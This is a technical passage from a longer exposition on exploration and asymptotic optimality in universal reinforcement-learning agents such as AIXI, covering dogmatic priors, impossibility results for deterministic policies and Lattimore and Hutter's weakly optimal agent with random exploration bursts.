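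Such a small change in programming language would matter little for passive prediction. The number of errors a universal predictor makes on a deterministic computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which changes by at most a constant when the language changes. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicts, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. But an agent that acts may never take the action that would correct its prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of language.

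### When Bayes-optimal agents do succeed

Hutter's self-optimising theorem, from *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, seems at first to contradict these results because it implies that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising wherever any policy is. Leike traces much confusion about the theorem to Hutter's 2005 book, which restates it without making clear which policy generates the histories.

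In Leike's formulation, a policy π acts in the true environment μ and generates the history h_t. The theorem requires a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, … such that for every environment ν in the class,

V*_ν(h_t) − V^{π_t}_ν(h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

Each π_t must therefore do nearly as well as possible in ν when it takes over at time t, even though μ and π generated the history. The theorem then guarantees that the Bayes-optimal policy also comes arbitrarily close to the optimal value in μ when it takes over at late times. This guarantee applies to histories that π generates, so proving that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal requires the condition to hold when π is the Bayes-optimal policy itself, for every μ in the class.

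The proof takes a few lines. Write π_B for the Bayes-optimal policy. No policy has a higher value under ξ than π_B, so in particular π_t does not. Averaging over environments with their posterior weights gives

w(μ | h_t) · (V*_μ − V^{π_B}_μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h_t) · (V*_ν − V^{π_t}_ν),

where every value is taken at h_t. By assumption, the right-hand side goes to zero. On the left, the posterior weight of μ stays above zero, so the gap in μ must go to zero.

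The theorem implies that an agent with enough data from someone else's exploration can safely switch to Bayes-optimal behaviour, but not that a Bayes-optimal agent would gather such data on its own. An agent that explores first also cannot tell when its beliefs are good enough to switch, because checking this would require knowing μ.

The condition does hold for ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes, in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, provided the effective horizon grows without limit. Let π_t be the policy that ignores the history before time t, explores the process from scratch, and then uses what it has found. For each process and any given accuracy, a fixed number of exploration steps is enough. Under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), exploring for 1,000 steps from step 1,000,000 uses about 0.1% of the remaining weight. The fraction used by a fixed number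 of steps keeps shrinking as t grows, so π_t satisfies the condition after any history, including one produced by the Bayes-optimal agent. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers only such processes is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal.

The growing horizon is essential. In the bandit from the beginning of this section, an agent with p = 0.005 and geometric discounting never tries the second arm. Under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), a single lost reward matters less as the agent's horizon lengthens, so the same agent tries the arm at about step 400. A longer horizon does not help in Orseau's environment, where the corridor lengthens as the horizon does.

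### The Bayesian reply

AIXI is right to stop exploring, judged by its own prior. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau proves that AIXI can be suboptimal in one sense but still calls its behaviour "the most rational one". Cohen, Catt and Hutter also consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

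If 1,000 copies of the bandit agent were distributed over the two possible environments in proportion to the prior, with p = 0.005, the untried arm would give a reward of 1 to five copies and 0 to the other 995. If all of them tried it, the five would gain 0.5 each, or 2.5 in total, while the rest would lose 0.005 each, or almost 5 in total. A schedule that forced every copy to explore would therefore remove the permanent gap for five copies, but the others would together lose more than those five gained.

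A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward from the first step, weighting each environment by its prior probability. An asymptotically optimal agent must succeed in the long run in every environment, however improbable, but its performance over any finite period does not matter. It could, for example, do nothing useful for its first billion steps.

The Bayesian reply depends on having a good prior. If the weights express well-founded beliefs, forced exploration wastes reward. But AIXI's weights depend on a choice of programming language, and with a dogmatic prior the same reply would justify pulling the worse arm forever. In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant granted that only a "fuzzy domain" of universal priors is good, and another asked for a definition. Leike considers requiring short translations between an acceptable programming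 language and a reference language, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem.

The same difficulty came up in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, in a discussion of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper. A reader asked why they did not recommend Bayes optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. The reply was that little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

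Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but it does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy chooses differently after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever for the original policy's choice and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in that environment. Leike therefore regards AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on its prior, and asymptotic optimality as the only standard he examined that is both objective and demanding enough to be useful.

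Recent work uses both standards. *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Orseau, bases its case for AIXI on average reward, the Bayesian standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, again including Hutter, notes that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in general. It cites the dogmatic prior and names additional exploration as a remedy. The paper's own Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions as well as their percepts, provably approach a "subjective" equilibrium when they interact. Each agent's policy is then nearly optimal under its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never tries.

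## How long and how often an agent must explore

An agent that stops exploring too soon can be given a rule that makes it explore, such as taking random actions at a rate that falls over time. Single random steps at rate 1/t are enough in a bandit with fixed reward distributions, but in an arbitrary computable environment a single step may give no evidence. A reward may depend on a long sequence of actions, like the combination of a lock, with no sign of progress until the sequence is complete.

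### Single steps and runs

Suppose the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, independently of its choices at other steps. The probability that it explores at both step t and step t+1 is then 1/(t(t+1)). As in the row of rooms, these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent explores twice in a row only finitely often. After step 1,000, the chance that it ever explores three times in a row is less than one in two million. If a reward requires three exploratory steps in a row, an agent that has not found it by then will almost certainly never find it, even though it continues to explore forever.

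A rate that falls more slowly helps, but it makes the agent explore more often. Runs of n exploratory steps recur forever only if the nth powers of the exploration rates sum to infinity. Among rates that fall as a power of t, t^(−1/n) is the fastest-falling rate that meets this condition. For runs of ten steps, an agent using this rate still explores about a quarter of the time after a million steps.

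The agent can instead make one random draw for a whole run of exploration. If it starts an exploration burst at step t with probability 1/t, and then explores for L_t steps without drawing again, full bursts recur forever, however long they are. Lattimore and Hutter built their weakly optimal agent this way. They remark that the agent needs the bursts, because without them there would be some environment where reaching a reward requires a run of exploration that the agent never completes.

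### A whole effective horizon

How long the runs must be depends on the discount function. Leike shows this with an infinite family of environments, ν_∞, ν_1, ν_2, and so on. Action β earns ε/2 in all of them, where ε is a small number. In ν_∞, action α never earns anything. ν_k is identical before step k, but from then on an unbroken run of α leads along a corridor to a place where every step earns 1. A corridor entered at step t is as long as the effective horizon H_t(ε). The agent cannot tell from its observations whether it is in the corridor or still at the starting point.

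With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps. β earns 0.005 per step. If the first 458 steps of the run earn nothing and every later step earns 1, the run is worth 0.99^458, or slightly more than 0.01, which is twice the value of choosing β forever.

Suppose that a deterministic agent in ν_∞ completes only finitely many runs of this length, and let k be later than the last of them. In ν_k the agent receives the same percepts as in ν_∞, so it takes the same actions. Its value is at most ε/2, while the optimal value is above ε. The gap therefore stays above ε/2 forever, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses. (Leike's text puts the gap above ε, but the numbers in the example give ε/2.) The requirement also applies to stochastic agents. If such an agent has a positive probability of completing only finitely many full runs in ν_∞, then in some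 ν_k its gap has a positive probability of never vanishing.

Leike also explains why the effective horizon is the natural length for an exploration phase. To choose well, the agent has to predict the value of policies it is not following, but on-policy convergence guarantees accurate predictions only for the policy that generates the history. If the agent follows another policy for a while, that policy generates the history, and the agent can learn its value. One effective horizon is long enough because later events can change the value by at most ε.

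The argument works for every ε > 0, so the runs must eventually exceed H_t(ε) however small ε is. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, that means 459 steps for ε = 0.01, 917 steps for ε = 0.0001 and 1,375 steps for ε = 0.000001. No fixed length is enough, but the length may increase as slowly as the designer likes. The runs must also contain the right actions. A corridor 459 steps long could require one particular sequence of α and β out of about 10^138 possible sequences, and the agent would have to keep exploring until it happened to try that one.

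### Why no deterministic policy is strongly optimal

A deterministic policy with these runs cannot be strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with two environments and two actions, up and down. In the first environment, μ, up always earns 1/2 and down always earns 0, so the optimal value is 1/2.

When γ = 0.99, a run of down actions must last at least 29 steps to cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight. A policy π that is about to start such a run earns nothing during it and at most 1/2 per step afterwards, so its value is at most 3/8. If π made infinitely many such runs, the gap between its value and the optimal value would be at least 1/8 infinitely often. A strongly optimal π must therefore make its last such run before some time T.

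The second environment, ν, matches μ until T. After that, up still earns 1/2, and down still earns 0 until the agent completes a run of down that covers a quarter of the remaining weight. From the last step of that run onwards, down earns 1. Since π never completes such a run after T, it has the same history in both environments, and its value in ν never exceeds 1/2.

An agent that switched to down for good at any later step would do better. With γ = 0.99, it would earn 0 for 28 steps and 1 at every step after that, so its value would be 0.99^28, or about 0.755. Under any discount function, the steps before the unlocking carry at most a quarter of the remaining weight, so the optimal value in ν is at least 3/4. From T onwards, π's value is therefore at least 1/4 below the optimal value at every step. π fails even the weak criterion in ν because it gave up its long runs to satisfy the strong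 criterion in μ.

The proof does not require π to be computable. A program for ν needs only the number T and a way to calculate the horizon. T may be impossible to work out from π, but it is a single number, so some program contains it. The discount function, however, must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but expect those functions to be pathological.

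No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 0 for the action the program chooses and 1 for any other. The optimal value is then always 1, while the policy's value is always 0.

### Where a stochastic policy escapes

Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to single actions, which makes every policy deterministic, and the first half of the proof depends on this. When a deterministic policy begins a run of 29 downs, the other 28 are already certain, so its value falls at once. A stochastic policy's value is an average over its future random choices, so beginning a run that is unlikely to continue hardly lowers it.

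Suppose at each step in μ, the agent chooses down with a small probability p, independently of its past choices. Its expected reward at each step is (1 − p)/2, so the gap is about p/2. The gap is no larger after the agent has chosen down 28 times in a row, because it will most probably choose up next. If p falls to zero, the gap does too.

If p also falls slowly enough, long runs of downs keep occurring forever. With p = 1/ln t, the probabilities of a run of 29 downs are of order 1/(ln t)^29, which sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent eventually unlocks the better reward in ν. The expected number of such runs does not reach 1 until around step 10^62, but asymptotic optimality has no time limit.

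Whether the theorem applies can depend on when the agent makes its random draws, even if its behaviour stays the same. If the agent made all its draws before the first step and wrote the results into its policy, it would take exactly the same actions, but the policy would be deterministic and the theorem would apply. An agent that draws once and then commits to a whole burst is in a similar position. In μ, the gap is already large after the first step of a burst of downs, because the rest of the burst is certain to follow.

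Lattimore and Hutter concluded that an agent essentially has to stop exploring to be strongly optimal, but as Leike stresses, this holds only for deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a stochastic agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes the earlier impossibility result as one about deterministic agents.

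### When exploration takes too much time

Weak optimality allows a deterministic agent to keep making long exploration runs, provided the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts a 459-step exploration run at every time step that is a power of two spends at most 9,639 of its first 1,048,576 steps exploring. This is less than 1%, and the share keeps falling.

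Exploring in rare runs no longer works under the discount 1/(k(k+1)). Half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t, so a run that covers the other half must last from t to 2t. When such a run ends, the agent has spent half its life on it, however rare these runs are. Lattimore and Hutter used this to prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discount.

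Their proof again starts from an environment μ in which up earns 1/2, but down now earns 1/2 − δ, for some δ between 0 and 1/2. Suppose a policy π chooses down at every step from t to 2t. At a step s within this run, the rest of the run carries a share 1 − s/(2t+1) of the remaining weight. This share exceeds 1/4 until s reaches 1.5t, so the gap exceeds δ/4 throughout the first half of the run. These steps make up a quarter of all the time up to 2t. At step 2t, the average gap is therefore at least

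¼ · δ/4 = δ/16.

If π makes infinitely many such runs, the average gap returns to this level infinitely often, so π is not weakly optimal in μ. The bound is conservative because the second half of the run also has a gap, and an approaching run lowers the value before it begins. With these losses included, the average gap at step 2t is about δ/4.

Suppose instead that π makes its last such run before some time T. Let δ = 1/4, and let the second environment ν match μ until the agent has chosen down at every step from some t ≥ T to 2t. After that, down earns 1 forever. (The printed definition of ν swaps the rewards of up and down between T and the unlocking, but the proof needs the version given here, in which π cannot tell the two environments apart.) Since π never unlocks the reward of 1, its value is at most 1/2. A policy that switched to down for good at a late step t would earn 1/4 per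 step for about half of the remaining weight and 1 per step for the rest, for a value of about 5/8. The gap between the two values is at least about 1/8 at every step from then on, and so is its long-run average.

If the agent makes infinitely many of these runs, its average gap in μ keeps returning to at least 1/64, but if it ever stops making them, it loses at least about 1/8 forever in ν. Shorter runs do not solve the problem. Exploring from t to 1.1t infinitely often still brings the average gap back to a fixed positive level, though a lower one. If the runs take up a vanishing share of the agent's lifetime, it never completes the long run that ν requires.

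The environments in these proofs are very simple. Lattimore and Hutter note that they involve no observations, so the results apply even to bandits. These are bandits only in a broad sense, because the reward for an action can depend on earlier actions.

### How fast the horizon may grow

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter expected the same result to hold for any computable discount function whose horizon is at least a fixed fraction of t at infinitely many steps, though they warned that the proof would probably be messy. Two years later Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, proved a general condition of this kind. In Leike's statement of the theorem, a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments only if, for every ε > 0,

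H_t(ε)/t → 0.

A long horizon at only some steps is enough to cause failure, even though the agent could explore at other times, because a long horizon does not shorten suddenly. If more than a fraction ε of the weight at step t lies beyond step t + ct, for some constant c > 0, then the same is true at every step from t to t + ct/2, and that weight is still at least ct/2 steps away. The horizon is therefore long for a fixed share of the steps up to t + ct/2.

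The table below applies the condition to common discount functions, with ε = 1/2. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the same half-weight horizon.

| Discount function | Weight γ_k | H_t(1/2) | At t = 1,000,000 | Does H_t/t go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.99^k | constant | 69 | Yes |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | about 1.39√t | about 1,390 | Yes |
| Power, exponent 10 | k^(−10) | about 0.08t | about 80,000 | No |
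| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | t | 1,000,000 | No |
| Power, exponent 1.5 | k^(−1.5) | about 3t | about 3,000,000 | No |
| Logarithmic tail | 1/(k(ln k)²), from k = 2 | about t² | about 10^12 | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | half the remaining life | depends on m | No long run exists |
| None | 1 | undefined | undefined | The weights have an infinite sum |

A "yes" means only that this theorem does not rule out a weakly optimal deterministic policy. Every power discount fails the condition, however large the exponent. For k^(−10), half of the remaining weight lies within the next 8% of the agent's age. This is a shorter horizon than the quadratic discount gives, but it still grows in proportion to t. More generally, the condition forces Γ_t to fall faster than every power of t, because it requires H_t(η) to be eventually at most t for every η > 0, and doubling t then multiplies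 Γ_t by at most η.

The theory does not cover the last two rows. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that a designer who chooses a fixed lifetime has to know it in advance. The usual hyperbolic discount, which weights a reward d steps ahead by 1/(1 + κd) for some constant κ, has an infinite sum, as does no discounting.

An agent could keep its horizon constant without geometric weights by counting only the next few rewards, in a window that moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent never gets any reward. The agent can collect a reward once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, or it can wait. If it counts only the current reward and the next one, it always plans to wait one more step and then collect. It makes the same plan again at the next step, so it waits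 forever. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.99, the agent collects at the ninth or tenth step, which are equally good.

The designer could also drop discounting and admit only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Lattimore and Hutter also considered this option in their 2011 paper. All their impossibility results still hold in this setting, but their proof that a weakly optimal agent exists does not.

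The condition conflicts with a good reason for choosing a far-sighted discount function. A growing horizon makes the Bayes-optimal agent strongly optimal in ergodic finite-state processes, where the necessary exploration does not grow with the horizon. In the class of all computable environments, the necessary exploration does grow, so looking further ahead does not reduce the relative loss from exploring.

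The theorem applies only to deterministic policies. In the up/down example with the quadratic discount, a stochastic policy can avoid both failures by splitting its long runs into pieces. It divides the time from 2^n to 2^(n+1) into m equal pieces. It chooses down throughout the first piece with probability q, and after each completed piece it continues to the next with probability q. Otherwise it chooses up until step 2^(n+1).

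At any moment the policy is committed to at most one piece, which carries less than 1/m of the remaining weight. The gap in μ is at most about δ(1/m + q), while the full run has probability q^m. If m is close to √(ln n) and q^m = 1/n, then m grows without limit and q goes to zero, so the gap vanishes. The probabilities 1/n still sum to infinity, so full runs occur infinitely often with probability 1. The policy is designed for this pair of environments and does not succeed in the whole class. However, Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for it, achieves optimality in mean in the whole class, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

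## Random bursts of exploration at rate 1/t

Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The agent acts on one model of its environment at a time, but occasionally takes a burst of random actions instead.

### How the agent works

The agent has a fixed list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, … of all deterministic computable environments. An environment is consistent with the history if, given the agent's actions, it would have produced exactly the percepts that the agent received. The agent has two actions, and at each step t it follows three rules:

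1. With probability 1/t, independently of all earlier draws, it starts a burst that covers every step from t to t + log t.
2. If step t falls within a burst, it tosses a fair coin to choose its action.
3. Otherwise it takes the best action for its current model, ν_t, which is the first environment on the list that is consistent with h_t.

The agent always has a model because the true environment μ is on the list and is always consistent with the history. The agent keeps drawing to decide whether to start a burst even while one is under way, so a new burst can extend an old one. An agent with more than two actions would choose uniformly among them during a burst. With natural logarithms, a burst that starts at step 1,000,000 lasts 14 steps.

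Suppose that action β always earns 1/2, and that the list begins with three environments. In μ_1, action α never earns anything. In μ_2, α earns 1 from step 1,000 onwards, and in μ_3 it earns 1 from step 1,000,000 onwards. The true environment is μ_3. The agent starts with μ_1 as its model and chooses β whenever it is not exploring. Early bursts do not change this, because α earns nothing at first.

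The first burst after step 1,000,000 almost certainly includes α, and the reward of 1 eliminates μ_1. The probability that no burst starts between steps 1,000,000 and N is about 1,000,000/N, so the agent has a 50% chance of noticing the change by step 2,000,000 and a 90% chance by step 10,000,000. At rate 1/t, the typical delay is about as long as the time before the change, so if the change had come at step 1,000, the agent would have had a 50% chance of noticing it by about step 2,000.

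The agent usually ends up with the true model, μ_3, because some burst between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000 has already eliminated μ_2. If no burst starts in that period, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening, the agent adopts μ_2 and keeps it forever. μ_2 is wrong about the past, but the best action under both models is α at every later step.

Leike and colleagues call this an MDL agent with bursts of random walks. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The agent follows this principle if its list orders environments from simple to complex. With such a list, Lattimore and Hutter expect it to behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. They also believe AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in the same way, but they left the proof as an open problem.

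### Why the model stops changing

The first of the proof's three parts shows that the agent changes its model only finitely many times. Once an environment is inconsistent with the history, it is inconsistent with every longer history, so the agent only moves down the list. The agent can never move past the true environment, μ, so if μ is in place 1,000, the agent discards at most 999 models.

After some time, the agent therefore always has the same model, ν. That time depends on the agent's random draws, and the agent cannot know that it has been reached. The final model can differ from μ, as in the example, but it correctly predicts every percept the agent receives.

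These correct predictions do not guarantee good actions, because an agent that never explored could keep μ_1 as its model forever and never find out about α. The second part of the proof therefore uses the bursts.

### Why a costly model cannot last

The model's loss at step t is the optimal value in μ minus the value in μ of the best policy for the agent's current model. Step t is high-loss if the loss is at least a fixed δ > 0. The agent's model is good enough on average if its average loss goes to zero.

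If the average loss does not go to zero, then for some δ > 0 it exceeds 2δ for infinitely many n. For each such n, steps with loss below δ contribute less than δ to the average, and no loss exceeds 1, so more than δn of the first n steps must have a loss of at least δ.

The probabilities 1/t at the costly steps then sum to infinity. We can choose infinitely many times n of this kind, each more than 2/δ times the previous one, n′. At least δn of the steps up to n are costly, and at most n′ < δn/2 of these come by time n′, so at least δn/2 come after it. Each of these has a burst probability of at least 1/n, so together they add at least δ/2 to the sum.

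The losses depend on the history, which depends on earlier bursts. For example, a burst that eliminates a bad model can make all later steps harmless. Lattimore and Hutter treat the losses as a fixed sequence and use the ordinary Borel–Cantelli lemma to argue that bursts start at costly steps infinitely often. That would follow if the costly steps were fixed in advance, but here they can change with earlier bursts.

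The conditional version of the lemma, due to Paul Lévy and already used for GLIE policies, covers this case. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events occur if their probabilities, each calculated given everything that happened before, sum to infinity. The history h_t determines the current model and whether step t is costly, while the draw at step t is independent of the past. The conditional probability that a burst starts at a costly step t is therefore 1/t if the step is costly and 0 otherwise. Bursts start at costly steps infinitely often whenever the average loss fails to go to zero. (To apply the lemma, one fixes δ first and repeats the argument for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.)

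Each of these bursts has a fixed chance of exposing the model's error. Under geometric discounting, there is an h, independent of t, such that less than δ/2 of the remaining discount weight lies after step t + h. All sufficiently late bursts are therefore long enough to cover steps t to t + h. If the model correctly predicted the results up to step t + h of both the best action sequence from step t in μ and the best one according to the model, its estimate of each sequence's value would be off by less than δ/2. Since the model rates the second sequence at least as highly as the first, the second would be worse in μ by less than δ, and step t would not be costly.

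At least one of the two sequences must therefore refute the model by step t + h. A burst consists of coin tosses, so it begins with that particular sequence of h + 1 actions with probability

2^−(h+1).

(The corresponding lemma in the paper considers only the best sequence in μ, which is not always enough. Suppose up earns 1/2 in both environments, while down earns 0 in μ and 1 according to the model. Choosing up never refutes the model, but choosing down refutes it at once.)

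This probability is the same for every sufficiently late burst at a high-loss step, whatever happened in earlier bursts. If there were infinitely many such bursts, the agent would discard infinitely many models with probability 1. But it can discard only finitely many, so the average loss must go to zero.

The argument also bounds the expected number of sufficiently long, non-overlapping bursts that start at costly steps. If μ is in place i on the list, this number is at most (i − 1) · 2^(h+1), because each such burst has a chance of at least 2^−(h+1) of eliminating a model, and at most i − 1 models can be eliminated.

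### Why the bursts cost so little

The third part shows that the agent follows its model often enough to benefit from it. A burst lowers the agent's value while it lasts and shortly before it starts, because the agent's value at step t includes the rewards it will lose in a burst at step t + 10. For a given ε > 0, a step is called disturbed if any exploration occurs within the next H_t(ε) steps. At all remaining steps, the agent will follow its model for a full effective horizon, so its value is within ε of the value of always following the model.

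About ln n bursts start in the first n steps, and each disturbs at most about ln n + H_t(ε) steps. The expected number of disturbed steps grows like (ln n)², so their share of all steps goes to zero. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon H_t(ε) is 459 steps, and the expected number of disturbed steps in the first million is at most about 6,700, or 0.7%.

To show that the actual share of disturbed steps also vanishes, Lattimore and Hutter check it at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the share over the first 2^i steps exceeds any fixed positive threshold is at most of order i²/2^i. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the share exceeds the threshold at only finitely many of the checked steps. Between steps 2^i and 2^(i+1), the share is at most twice its value at 2^(i+1), so it goes to zero over all steps.

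The average gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at most the average loss from the model, plus the share of disturbed steps, plus ε. The first two terms go to zero and ε can be arbitrarily small, which proves weak optimality. The agent is not strongly optimal, because its value still drops each time it commits to a burst in an environment where random actions reduce reward.

Lattimore and Hutter remark that a designer can make the agent deterministic by replacing its draws and coin tosses with fixed Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every test of randomness that a program can carry out. The resulting policy is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, not just with probability 1. The proof is delicate, and they warn that it may not extend to stochastic environments.

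### Why the environments must be deterministic

The agent rejects a model only when an observation contradicts it. In a stochastic environment this may never happen, because a wrong model may give every possible history a positive probability. Suppose the first environment on the list is a bandit in which an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, while the true probability is 0.9. After 900 successes in 1,000 pulls, the first environment is extremely improbable, but the history is still possible under it. The agent therefore keeps it as its model forever, however much it explores.

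Aslanides gives the example of an agent with a slightly noisy video feed. No single frame can rule out an environment that allows for noise, so an agent that always acts on the simplest unrefuted model can keep using a bad one. Lattimore and Hutter thought a modified agent could handle stochastic environments, but expected the analysis to be messy.

### Which exploration rates work

Lattimore and Hutter prove their theorem only for the rate 1/t. They do not give the range of other rates that would work, but a calculation based on their proof does. Suppose the agent starts bursts at step t with probability p_t, that p_t never rises, and that each burst lasts about ln t steps.

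At the lower end, it is not enough for the rates to sum to infinity. The rate 1/(t ln t) has an infinite sum, so an agent using it explores forever. Now let β always earn 1/2, and let α earn 1 only in windows of time from n to 2n, where n = 2^(2^k) for k = 11, 12, 13 and so on. At all other times α earns nothing. The expected number of bursts that start in the k-th window is about

ln(ln 2n / ln n) = ln(1 + 2^−k),

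which is less than 2^−k. Over all the windows, the expected total is less than 0.001.

If the list begins with the environment in which α never gives reward, the agent therefore has more than a 99.9% chance of never exploring during a window. It tries α infinitely often between windows, always without reward, and keeps choosing β. For most of each window, it receives a reward of 1/2 when it could receive 1. Each window takes up half of the time elapsed by its end, so the average gap in reward keeps returning to about 1/4.

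With the rate 1/t, the expected number of bursts in each window is about ln 2, or 0.69, however late the window comes. The agent therefore explores in infinitely many windows with probability 1. The same reasoning works for any rate c/t with c > 0, because the proof requires only that the sum of the rates over the suboptimal steps be infinite, and replacing 1/t by c/t multiplies that sum by c.

A rate that falls essentially faster than 1/t fails in some environment. If t·p_t comes arbitrarily close to zero, then for every k there is a time n at which n·p_n is below 2^−k. The expected number of bursts that start between n and 2n is then at most about 2^−k. The agent therefore fails in an environment where α yields reward only in such windows, and this environment is computable if the schedule is. A non-increasing rate must therefore keep t·p_t above some positive constant.

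Bursts must be rare enough that the share of time the agent spends in them goes to zero. If a burst starts at step t with probability p_t and lasts L_t steps, the average of p_t·L_t over the first n steps must go to zero as n grows. If bursts last ln t steps and start at rate 1/ln t, the product is always 1. Because some bursts overlap, the agent then spends about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of its time exploring in the long run. Lowering the rate slightly, to 1/(ln t)², is enough to make the share go to zero, though the product is still about 7% at a million steps.

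The table compares several rates over the first million steps, counting ln t steps for each burst.

| Rate p_t | Expected number of bursts | Exploratory steps | Weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.6 | about 1 | No, exploration stops |
| 1/(t ln t), from t = 2 | 3.4 | about 13 | No, it can miss recurring windows |
| 1/t | 14 | about 95 | Yes |
| 1/√t | about 2,000 | about 24,000 (2.4%) | Yes |
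| 1/ln t, from t = 3 | about 79,000 | about 65% of all steps | No, the share does not vanish |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | about three quarters of all steps | No, the share rises towards 100% |

An agent that starts bursts at a constant rate of 0.1 ends up exploring almost all the time because its bursts keep getting longer. At step t, it avoids exploration only if none of the last ln t draws started a burst, and the probability of this, 0.9^(ln t), goes to zero. If it explored in single steps instead of bursts, it would explore only 10% of the time.

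The length of the bursts is also flexible, as long as it grows without limit. At rate 1/t, bursts of √t steps would take up about 2,000 of the first million steps, or 0.2%. The proof requires bursts of 528 steps to guarantee that they cover a loss of 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Bursts of √t steps reach this length by about step 280,000, whereas bursts of ln t steps don't reach it until about step 10^229.

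### Random bursts and growing horizons

If the effective horizon grows with t, the bursts must become longer, and coin tosses are less likely to produce the right sequence. Lattimore and Hutter expected their theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than a constant times log t, if the designer adjusts the length and rate of the bursts. A short calculation suggests that, with coin tosses, the horizon must grow more slowly than that.

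Suppose that for some ε the horizon is 2 log₂ t steps, and that a better reward requires an unbroken run of α of that length. If an agent chooses every action by tossing a coin, the probability that such a run begins at step t is

2^(−2 log₂ t) = t^−2.

These probabilities have a finite sum, so even constant exploration produces only finitely many complete runs. Any horizon proportional to log t causes this problem once ε is small enough, because squaring ε roughly doubles the horizon. For example, squaring ε repeatedly turns a horizon of 0.1 log₂ t into one longer than 2 log₂ t.

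Coin tosses work for horizons that grow more slowly than log t. The chance of the right sequence then falls more slowly than every power of t, so bursts of log₂ t steps at rate 1/√t are frequent enough to find it. The bursts still take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

### How long the agent may take

Weak optimality doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and with random bursts it can take extremely long. For example, suppose a lock opens after the agent chooses down and then five further actions in the right order. Until it opens, up earns 1/2 and down earns 0, and afterwards every action earns 1. A wrong action jams the lock until the agent has chosen up 100 times in a row, so each burst allows only one attempt. Once the agent has chosen down, the attempt succeeds with probability 1/32.

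The agent needs 32 bursts on average to find the combination. At rate 1/t, the expected number of bursts in n steps is about ln n, so 32 bursts take about e^32 steps, or 80 trillion. Each extra action in the combination doubles the number of bursts needed and squares the time, so a combination one action longer would take 64 bursts and about e^64 steps, or 6 × 10^27.

The agent's chance of opening the lock within the first million steps is less than one in four. The probability that the lock is still shut after n steps falls only in proportion to n^(−1/32), so halving it takes about 4 billion times as many steps. The agent eventually opens the lock with probability 1, but the average waiting time is infinite.

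A higher rate shortens the wait. At 1/√t, the agent starts 32 bursts in about 300 steps, though these early bursts are too short to be of much use. By step 10,000 it has started about 200 bursts, most of them long enough for an attempt. But the agent also explores more in environments where there is nothing to find, taking about 24,000 exploratory steps in the first million instead of 95. No rate helps much with long combinations. For the 528-step bursts in the earlier example, the proof guarantees only about a 1 in 10^159 chance that each burst exposes the error.

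### Why no program can be weakly optimal

The agent is not computable, even with a source of random numbers. To find its model, it has to check which environments are consistent with the history, but no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. Some programs produce correct percepts for a long time and then run forever without producing another. An agent that simulated such a program would wait forever for its next prediction, and no general method can identify these programs in advance.

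A better design cannot remove this limitation entirely, because for any computable deterministic policy, some computable environment always rewards the action the policy does not choose. This argument by Lattimore and Hutter holds for every discount function, but it fails for an incomputable policy such as the burst agent, because the environment built from it would also be incomputable and therefore outside the class.

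No environment can contradict a stochastic policy with certainty, because the policy's random choices cannot be predicted. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable stochastic policy could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues state that a simple modification of the argument rules out strong optimality for stochastic policies too, but give no details.

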